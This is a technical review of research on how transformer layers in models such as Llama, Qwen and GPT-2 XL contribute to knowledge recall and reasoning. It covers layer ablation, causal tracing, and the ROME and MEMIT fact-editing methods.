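How researchers score a test can change which layers seem important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. Two methods compared the probabilities the model gave to the available answers, and only the earliest layers seemed to matter. The third method let the model write until it reached an answer, and removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

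The questions and the removed layers were the same, so where knowledge is stored can't explain the difference. The likelihood methods only require the model to give the right option more probability than a few others. Writing an answer also requires it to stay on topic, keep to a usable format and finish. A layer that matters only for writing may supply one of these skills rather than knowledge of the subject.

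Knowledge tests scored by likelihood give much the same results as MMLU. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer of Llama lowered accuracy by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing a middle or late layer had a negligible effect. Gromov and colleagues instead report steady harm on HellaSwag, perhaps because they removed blocks of layers rather than single ones. On a test that required looking up the value paired with a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, while removing a later layer had almost no effect.

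To test reasoning, Song and colleagues had models write out solutions to GSM8K problems. In Qwen3-8B, the largest drops in score came from removing layers 6, 23 and 35, and reached more than 0.5. Layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, and removing the last layer harms most models on most tasks, so this drop is poor evidence that reasoning takes place there. Removing certain single attention heads in layer 35 lowered the score by about 0.6, which at least narrows down the source of the damage.

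The results for Llama don't fit well with their summary, which says that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. A separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K found that accuracy was most sensitive to removing shallow and middle layers, with drops of 0.6 or more. A version of the model trained on another model's reasoning scored higher and was slightly less sensitive to losing deep layers, but it was still most sensitive to losing early and middle ones. This is closer to Nepal and colleagues' finding that the same layers stay critical after such training than to the summary's claim that the training reshapes how the model uses depth.

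In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a single layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 on MathQA, which is multiple choice, but by up to ten times as much on GSM8K, which requires a written solution. This suggests that much of the fragility in maths comes from having to write out a long solution. The comparison is rough, because a multiple-choice score can't fall far below chance and the two benchmarks contain different problems.

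### Knowledge below, reasoning above?

Taken together, these studies agree that removing layers tends to harm written maths more than knowledge tests. They disagree about where the important layers are:

| Study | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | MMLU flat until 20 to 55% of layers are gone | GSM8K falls with any pruning |
| *Llama SLayer 8B* | Shallow layers matter most | Accuracy drops to zero, so no location |
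| Nepal and colleagues | No layer stands out on TriviaQA | Layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama, 23 of 28 in Qwen |
| Song and colleagues | Early layers by likelihood; middle and deep ones too when writing | Shallow and middle layers in Llama; layers 6, 23 and 35 of 36 in Qwen3 |

Llama's critical layers for maths are in the middle, so the popular summary that lower layers store knowledge and upper layers reason fits only some of these rows. A lower knowledge score after removing an early layer also doesn't show that the layer stored the knowledge, because the removal can leave a model unable to write coherent text, which would lower its score on any knowledge test.

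Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, treat the division as a hypothesis and look for signs of it in unmodified models. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B on the questions of 24 benchmarks and measured the share of entries in the stream that were close to zero at the last token of each question. In layers 0 to 3, this share varied between benchmarks but did not differ significantly between those that mostly test knowledge and those that mostly test reasoning. Adding the same ending, "Answer:", to every question considerably changed how the benchmarks ranked by this share, so a large part of the variation came from how the questions ended.

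Wang and colleagues did find that the layers where a probe could read the right answer, before the model had written anything, differed by type of question. For two sets of biomedical and science questions, probes became more accurate through the middle and late layers in all three models. For logic and maths questions, probe accuracy in Llama and OLMo stayed close to the score from always choosing the most common option, and in Qwen it rose only moderately above that score. The difference remained when they swapped the prompt templates of the two groups.

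This contrast does not show that knowledge sits in the lower layers. If anything, answers to knowledge questions become readable fairly high in the stack, though a fact can be stored well below the layer where a probe first detects the answer. For maths, the answer may not exist anywhere in the model yet, because the model normally has to write out the steps first. Wang and colleagues did no ablation or patching, so they claim only an association between the type of task and the pattern.

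### When damage misleads

Small drops on factual tests are easy to misread because later layers can compensate for a removed layer, which is called self-repair. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 1.5 logits, and one layer contributes 2 to that lead. Without self-repair, removing the layer would put the right answer 0.5 behind, and the model would get the question wrong. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, as happens for layers in the middle of Chinchilla 7B, the lead shrinks by only 0.6, to 0.9. The model still answers correctly, so accuracy doesn't fall even though the layer contributed more than the whole lead.

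Self-repair could therefore partly explain the flat TriviaQA curves. Lad and colleagues also suggest it as a possible reason for the robustness they saw in the second half of their models, but they didn't test it separately from other kinds of redundancy. Finding the backup routes for a single fact requires removing several layers together.

Measuring the logit of the right answer as well as accuracy would reveal some of the damage that accuracy alone misses when a layer is removed. Comparing the layer's direct and total effects would reveal the part that later layers compensate for.

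Conversely, a large drop in performance doesn't prove that the removed layer held knowledge, because the layer may only have carried or shaped a signal. The clearest example is the first layer, which Lad and colleagues regard as an extension of the embedding that turns raw token vectors into the form all later layers use. Without it, those layers receive input unlike anything in their training, so the model can fail to name the capital of France even if the weights that encode this fact are untouched.

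Healing, a small amount of fine-tuning after pruning, gives an idea of how much of the damage can be repaired. In the experiments by Gromov and colleagues, pruning without healing eventually reduced next-word prediction to the level of random guessing, and healing brought it back to near its original level. The fine-tuning text was far too small to teach a model language from scratch, so most of what the model needs to predict language must have survived in the remaining layers. MMLU scores did not recover past the pruning threshold, which could mean that the facts were gone or that this amount of web text didn't teach the model to use them in a multiple-choice test.

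It is still unclear whether layer 23 of Qwen performs a step that mathematical reasoning needs or puts numbers into a form that later layers can read. Healing the model on text without any maths and then repeating GSM8K would help distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy returned, neighbouring layers could probably take over the layer's contribution easily.

### Training models without some of their MLPs

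The layers of a trained model are trained to work with each other's output, so removing part of one can disrupt the rest. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided this problem by removing the MLPs from some layers before training. They kept attention in every layer and enlarged the remaining MLPs to keep the total number of parameters almost the same. The layers with enlarged MLPs made up 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of all layers and sat at the bottom, middle or top of the model.

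They trained models with 285 million parameters and 12 layers, and with 570 million parameters and either 24 or 40 layers. Concentrating the MLPs in 10 or 30% of the layers usually made the model worse, while 70 or 90% often made it slightly better than the standard design. They then trained 40-layer models with 1.2 billion parameters, using 70% in each position. Compared with the standard model, the scores changed as follows, in per cent of the original score:

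| Position of the MLPs | Average over nine measures | zsRE (facts) | ARC Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 70% | +0.69 | +2.04 | −0.60 |
| Middle 70% | +1.29 | +3.06 | −3.60 |
| Top 70% | +0.52 | +2.55 | +3.90 |

All three models trained from scratch with some MLPs missing did better than the standard model on factual questions. A model can therefore learn facts similarly well whether it lacks MLPs in its top 12 layers, its bottom 12, or six at each end. Removal after training can't show this, because it tests only where one trained model stores its facts, not whether they had to be stored there.

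The advantage of the middle position is less certain. A gain of 3% on a score of 30 would be less than one point, and the differences between positions are even smaller. In the smaller models, the best average came from the top 90% when the model had 12 layers, the middle 70% when it had 24 and the bottom 90% when it had 40. Ikeda and colleagues favour the middle 70% because it ranked among the top three each time.

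They also scored each layer's importance by dividing the loss of every configuration equally among the layers without an MLP and averaging over configurations. The middle layers scored highest, but the design favours them. A layer at the centre loses its MLP only in configurations where half or fewer of the layers have one, and these tend to do badly wherever the MLPs are. Layers at the ends also lose theirs in configurations where 70% or 90% of layers have one, which do well. None of the models had MLPs at both ends but none in the middle, which would have been the most direct test of whether MLPs matter most in the middle layers.

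In the 12-layer model with MLPs in the top 90%, the first two layers had attention but no MLP, and its average score was 4.72% above the standard model's, the best of its size. Lad and colleagues found that skipping the first layer of a trained model is catastrophic, but they removed the attention step as well as the MLP, so the two experiments don't match exactly. Still, the contrast suggests that the early MLPs of a standard model are hard to remove because later layers have come to rely on their output, and that other layers could have learned to do the same work.

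## Tracing facts to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL

Removing layers shows which ones a model needs for a test as a whole, but not where it stores a particular fact. In 2022, researchers traced individual facts, such as the location of the Space Needle, through GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that the MLPs in a band of middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. This is the best-known case for localised storage.

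### The MLP as a lookup table

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the MLP, without its constant offsets, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Row $k_i$ of the first matrix is the "key" of neuron $i$, and row $v_i$ of the second matrix is its "value". The dot product of the input and the key is large when the input points in the key's direction, and $f$ sets negative results to zero. Each neuron adds its value to the stream in proportion to how well the input matches its key. A neuron whose key matches "Space Needle" and whose value points towards "Seattle" would store the tower's location.

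Geva and colleagues tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten random neurons in each layer, found the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, though a pattern only had to occur in at least three of the 25 texts. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns concerned wording, such as texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, more patterns concerned topics, such as television shows.

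The researchers multiplied each value by the output matrix, as in the logit lens, and compared its top token with the token that came next in the text that most activated its neuron. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but in the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Some upper-layer neurons therefore pair a context with its continuation, but the clearest examples include stock phrases. One value in layer 15 favours "part", which is the correct next word in 92% of the 50 texts that most activate its neuron, such as one that ends with "owing in large". An MLP can evidently work as a memory for text patterns, but this doesn't show that it stores facts about the world.

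A layer also mixes many of its entries. A typical input activated 10 to 50% of the neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token wasn't the top token of any of its neurons. Researchers still use this picture of the MLP. For instance, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from it.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) makes the finer-grained claim that a small number of identifiable neurons express a given fact. It scores each neuron by its contribution to the probability of the right answer. Suppressing the top-scoring neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The tests used fill-in-the-blank prompts. The paper leaves open how these neurons interact, and if a fact needs several of them together, it could be distributed across them even though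 each one can be identified.

### Three runs of one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts without first choosing neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt under three conditions. With "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save the stream at every token after every layer.
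2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model can still tell that the prompt asks for a place, but not what is located there. "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put the saved clean vector back. All later computation proceeds normally from there.

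They repeat the third run for every combination of token and layer. The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer $o$ that its restoration brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

As an invented example, suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 with noise, and 0.65 after restoring one state. The indirect effect of that state is then 0.60, and the total effect of the noise is 0.75.

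Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring a single state helped most in two places. One is the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which is unsurprising, because the model reads its prediction from there. The other is the last token of the subject, in layers around the fifteenth. To separate the two parts of a layer, they also restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs:

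| What they restored | Token | Where the average peaks | Indirect effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream at one layer | Last of the subject | Layer 15 | 8.7 in the main text, about 6.5 from the appendix |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | Last of the subject | Around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last of the subject | | 1.6 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last of the prompt | Around layer 32 | 8.0 |

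MLPs and attention clearly differ in their effects at the subject, but the rows for separate components cover ten layers at a time. Meng and colleagues report only in an appendix that they did this because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention step generally had a negligible effect. Although they used the experiment to argue for localised storage, they found no single layer whose MLP was enough, and they infer that the decisive information accumulates across layers.

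Averaging also hides differences between facts. When the researchers chose the best position for each prompt, restoring one state at the last subject token raised the answer's probability to 19.5% on average, and restoring the best run of ten MLPs raised it to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Picking the maximum from many attempts inflates these figures somewhat. The best token to restore also varies. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", it is "Windows", presumably because that word is already associated with Microsoft.

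### Why a state matters in the middle

A restored state at layer 15 includes everything that the lower layers have written at that token, so its high indirect effect doesn't show that layer 15 did anything special. If one restores the state too early, later layers at that token still have to gather the rest of the name from other tokens, which are noisy. If one restores it too late, attention has already carried corrupted information to the end of the prompt. The peak falls between the two, so its location depends both on when the information arrives and on when other tokens read it.

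To locate the lookup more precisely, Meng and colleagues also restored a state at the last subject token while holding all the MLPs at that token at their corrupted outputs. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not have this effect. Apparently, a clean state in the low layers identifies the subject, the middle MLPs have to turn this into the subject's properties, and after that the answer no longer depends on them. This is better evidence for a lookup in the middle MLPs than the peak itself, because it separates recognising a name from recalling something about it.

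Meng and colleagues' full hypothesis is that each middle MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds properties it has memorised, and that attention in high layers copies the accumulated result to the last token. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, citing a finding that changing the order of layers has little effect. The hypothesis would place facts in the middle-layer MLPs at one token of the prompt, though several of these MLPs might hold a fact jointly or redundantly.

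GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion, 44 layers) showed the same pattern, but attention in the first few layers at the last subject token had more effect than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or that a shallower model has to assemble the subject's name in fewer layers.

### Writing a fact into one matrix

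If a middle MLP can store a fact, one should be able to insert a new one by changing its weights. Meng and colleagues tried this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters only the second matrix $W$ of one MLP. They treat this matrix as a memory that maps keys to values, so that $Wk \approx v$ for every stored pair. A key here is the whole pattern of neuron activations that enters $W$, whereas in the lookup table described earlier each neuron had a key of its own. To make a new key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$ while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible, one sets

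$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The added term is the product of a column and a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. $C = KK^\top$, where $K$ collects the keys of ordinary text, summarises which directions these keys usually take; the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $v_* - Wk_*$ times the factor

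$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Suppose keys have two entries and ordinary text uses the first much more than the second, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the new key is (1, 1), then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. The key (1, 0) receives 20% of the shift and the key (0, 1) receives 80%. Without $C$, each would receive 50%. The formula reduces the shift in the directions that the sample text uses most and increases it in the others.

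To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key for the tower. The researchers run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" after 50 random openings of two to ten tokens, and average the neuron activations at the last subject token. They then use gradient-based optimisation to find the value, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. They change the weights after computing both the key and the value.

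They tested the method on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that they compiled. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same for reworded prompts, and the neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer stays ahead. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low value pulls down sharply. For GPT-2 XL, the results were:

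| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects or failed to produce it when the prompt was reworded, while ROME did well on both. Editing at knowledge neurons barely changed the answers, which is evidence against that method of editing GPT-2 XL. The neurons may still play a part in recall, since the edit only added a scaled embedding of the answer to their output weights. ROME worked best at the location identified by tracing, the last subject token in the middle layers, and its edits carried over to paraphrases most reliably at the 18th layer.

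These scores overstate how completely an edit installs a new fact. A paraphrase counts as a success even if the new answer is only slightly more probable than the old one, and the gap between the two averaged 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but only 62.7 on paraphrases. The edit also works in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, changing the model's answer to a prompt about Seattle's famous landmark requires a separate edit. One would expect this if the lookup starts from the subject's name.

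ROME shows that the model can use a fact placed in a middle MLP. The optimisation searches for a vector that produces "Paris" and doesn't have to find or delete an existing entry for "Seattle", which could remain in other layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits can also succeed outside the layers that tracing identifies.

### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. To make thousands of edits, the same group developed MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). MEMIT first computes a target value for the residual stream at the last subject token, after the top layer of a chosen band, that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits the band's MLPs from the bottom up, because each edit changes the input to the layers above. With six layers, the first edit aims to close a sixth of the gap between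 the current value and the target, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that all six contribute about equally.

MEMIT spreads the change across layers because smaller changes to the weights leave a model more robust. If a given change in output requires an equally large weight change at any layer, six edits of one sixth each have a combined squared size of 6 × (1/6)², or a sixth of that of a single full edit. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the aim as not overburdening one layer. MEMIT is therefore weak evidence about how models naturally store facts. Training may spread facts across layers for similar reasons, but the success of a six-layer edit doesn't show that it does.

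Making many edits does show what else depends on these matrices. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to the MLPs in layers 9 to 14 of the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 7B. Accuracy fell from 59 to 53% on MMLU and from 77 to 35% on GSM8K. When they estimated $C$ from a mixture of the model's own training data instead of Wikipedia, accuracy on GSM8K fell only to 49%. Encyclopaedic text apparently does little to protect the directions used in mathematics. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether the model loses the ability to reason or just the format of a worked solution. In either case, the matrices edited to store new facts are also used for mathematics, so these layers are not devoted to facts, even if facts are localised there.

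### From the subject to the answer

Tracing shows where restoring a state can recover the answer, but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

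The first stage takes place at "Music", the last token of the subject. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to list the 50 most probable tokens there and measured what share of them appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gave tokens such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark", although the prompt can concern only one property. Setting the outputs of ten early MLPs to zero lowered the share by about 88% on average, while removing ten attention steps lowered it by less than 30%.

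Next, the last token of the prompt collects information about the relation, here ownership, and then about the subject. The researchers showed this by blocking the last token's attention to other tokens over a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in higher layers.

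In the final stage, attention picks the property that the relation calls for. When outputs at the last token were read through the logit lens, at least one attention step had the model's answer as its top token in 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. Attention does more than copy a finished answer, since the same answer ranked only around 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation. Attention extracted the answer up to 50% less often when that representation was replaced with one from an early layer, so it relies on what the MLPs have added by the final stage.

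This sequence fits the skip test on Llama 3.1 70B, where late layers affected the current prediction but had little effect on later tokens. If a later token picks up facts about the subject through attention, those facts must be in place well before the final layers. The sequence also spreads recall over more layers than the localised account does, since early MLPs supply many properties and attention in much later layers selects one. Meng and colleagues emphasised a middle band, but both studies found that MLPs do most of the processing at the subject. The trace's peak at layer 15 of 48 is also only about a third of the way up the model.

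### Facts in attention heads

Attention heads may store associations between subjects and answers as well as select information. Geva and colleagues multiplied together the matrices that determine what a head reads and writes, and translated the product into a map from tokens to tokens. In GPT-2 XL, 30.2% of the extractions involved a head whose map placed the answer among the ten strongest associations for a token of the subject's name, compared with 39.3% in GPT-J. The associations in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently involved heads held hundreds each.

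If these heads use their maps during recall, a model stores some facts in attention weights as well as in MLP weights. The analysis can't quite establish this, because it applies the heads' weights to raw token embeddings, while a head in layer 30 receives a representation that the MLPs have already changed a great deal. A head's weights might map "Beats" directly to "Apple" even though the head relies mainly on "Apple" information that an MLP added earlier. The two sources could also be redundant.

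Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that some model families rely on attention in the early layers to recall facts. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLP outputs had large effects, as in the original study. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, restoring early attention outputs had the largest effects, concentrated in the fourth layer. But holding these attention outputs at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect of restoring the stream.

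Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a test that doesn't suppress attention enough. When they instead set whole outputs to zero over five layers at a time, early attention contributed more than the MLPs in both models. But early attention might only assemble the subject's name, much as the head in the "Nobel Peace" example copies "Nobel", in which case it could have a large indirect effect without storing the fact. The two models are also not fully independent cases, because the DeepSeek model is a Qwen model with further training.

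### Ten layers of Qwen3-8B

Kwon and colleagues traced facts in newer models to decide which layers to edit. They used 100 prompts from CounterFact and divided each indirect effect by the total effect of the noise:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{relative}} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means that restoring one state brings the answer all the way back. These are the highest averages at the last subject token, before and after the models' training to follow instructions:

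| Model | Layers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 32 | 0.34 at layer 11 | 0.31 at layer 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.28 at layer 4 | 0.34 at layer 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.83 at layer 8 | 1.11 at layer 14 |

On the same scale, GPT-2 XL peaks between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on which of its two published figures one uses, so OLMo and Llama are close to it and Qwen is the exception. Kwon and colleagues write that the tuned Qwen3-8B exceeds 0.8 in all of layers 8 to 17, and they infer that storage is highly localised. But their table gives values from 0.70 to 1.11 for these ten layers, with four layers below 0.8. The tuned OLMo-2 has a lower, broad profile, with values between 0.20 and 0.31 in layers 8 to 14.

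Qwen's values may be inflated. Only 41 of the 100 prompts were usable for the tuned model, and to qualify, the noise only had to lower the probability of the right answer by more than one percentage point. The relative effect is the probability regained through restoration divided by this drop, so a small drop can produce a very large ratio. If the right answer has a probability of 0.12 in the clean run, 0.10 with noise and 0.16 after restoration, the relative effect is 3. A few prompts like this could push an average above 1.

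Even if the values are accurate, they are total effects, which overlap, so they aren't shares of a stored fact. Qwen's ten values add up to about 8.4. One MLP could have written the fact by layer 8, and the next nine layers could have left it in the residual stream. Or layer 8 could contain only a clear representation of the subject, from which the MLPs above it retrieve the fact together. Restoring the whole stream gives a high value in both cases. Freezing the later MLPs, as Meng and colleagues did, would distinguish the two cases. Finding out how many of these layers the model needs would require experiments that restore or remove several layers at once.

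A strong, steady effect over ten layers is better evidence about which tokens carry the information than about which layers store the fact. It suggests that, in Qwen, nearly all the information the answer needs from the subject passes through the subject's last token. OLMo's lower values could mean that more of this information passes through other tokens of the name, or that it moves to other tokens before it is complete. Neither would mean that the weights storing the fact are more widely spread. The peak can also move for reasons that have little to do with storage. In Qwen3-8B, it is six layers higher after instruction tuning, although the model presumably learned most of its facts before then.

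## Whether the traced layer is the best layer to edit

ROME edits a middle layer because causal tracing found large effects there. This choice assumes that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues supported this with averages over many facts, but individual facts differ. In GPT-J, tracing places many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which such methods usually edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing layers 4 to 9 should work less well for these facts.

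### 652 facts in GPT-J

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, the researchers measured a tracing effect, the share of the lost probability that returns when they restore the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLPs. They took the token where this worked best. They also made a ROME edit at a range of layers and scored how far it raised the probability of a new, false answer:

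$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, if an edit raises the model's probability of answering "Sweden" when asked where a university in Madrid is from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores, over all facts and layers, each piece of information explains:

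| Known in advance | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once one knows the layer, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% figure probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer and the others, since the average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. An edit at the subject's last token can hardly work in the last layer, because no attention step remains to carry the new answer to the end of the prompt. Nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Scores on reworded prompts varied more. For these, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing results raised this only to 30.3%, so tracing is a weak guide to where to edit even when scores vary.

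The researchers got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. They also found that the best layer depends on what an edit should preserve. Editing later layers was generally better at keeping the model's other descriptions of the subject intact, while editing earlier layers mostly gave better results on the remaining measures.

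### Erasing, strengthening and forcing a fact

Writing in a false answer may not require knowing where the true one is, but erasing the true one should. The researchers therefore compared five editing tasks, using ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning with limited weight changes in either one layer or five. The last column shows the most that tracing added to the variance explained by the layer, over the four methods:

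| Task | Goal for a university in Madrid | Added by tracing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run likely | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

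Fact forcing uses the same noisy input and the same target as causal tracing. Tracing helped somewhat here, but only with fine-tuning. It raised the explained variance from 63.4 to 66.6% for fine-tuning over five layers, but by only 0.3 points for ROME. Even in this task, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each one.

The researchers attribute the exception to the noisy input, because the other tasks rule out the choice of answer and the direction of the change as causes. Tracing thus seems slightly useful for finding where one can repair a noisy run, but almost useless for finding where one can best erase a fact.

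### Knowledge or word patterns?

A high rewrite score also does not show what the edit changed. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied fact-locating methods to grammar, where right and wrong answers are easier to define. They used sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for the neurons that contribute most to the right choice.

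The search found a neuron in layer 10 that supports the singular words "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 that supports the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search hadn't included them. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together, which only partly matches the grammatical rule.

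Silencing these neurons seldom changed the model's choice. In the original test, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop in four such tests. The same kind of edit is also unreliable for facts. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which its success rates ranged from 1.7% to 47.9%.

ROME changed the answer in more than 96% of test cases on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but the changes were narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, its answer was a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". ROME also scored much lower on larger sets of reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited prompts.

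From this, Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs hold "token expression patterns", which fall short of knowledge. The evidence supports this conclusion more strongly for what edits write than for what training has stored. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for "toothache", "tooth pain" and even "odontalgia". Its MLPs might store this advice under several keys, only one of which ROME changed. In that case, the edit would fail to carry over to the other terms even if the MLPs held every entry for the fact. Similarly, backup neurons could explain why silencing one neuron rarely changes the choice.

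### The same fact in different words

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, rewording the prompt shouldn't move the result much. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, and demonstrate it on GPT-2 XL. For three prompts that the model completes with "Paris", tracing pointed to three different layers:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
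|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

The traced layer for the Space Needle's location moved between layers 14 and 18 in the same way. These observations come from single prompts chosen to demonstrate a tool, and Benz and colleagues acknowledge that the variation needs closer study. They also report that the traces tended to fall in the same general region of the model.

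Reporting only the layer with the highest recovery can exaggerate how far the peak moves between prompts. If restoring layers 12, 16 and 20 recovered 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 of the lost probability, a change of 0.02 could move the peak by four layers. The model's weights are the same for all three prompts, so the differences must come from how each prompt uses those weights or from which of several copies of the fact it reaches.

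In a second case study, the unedited model continues "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". The logit lens shows a related token first entering the top ten at layer 39 and "South" taking first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" is already in first place at layer 24. An edit at layer 7, the layer identified by tracing, gave a similar result.

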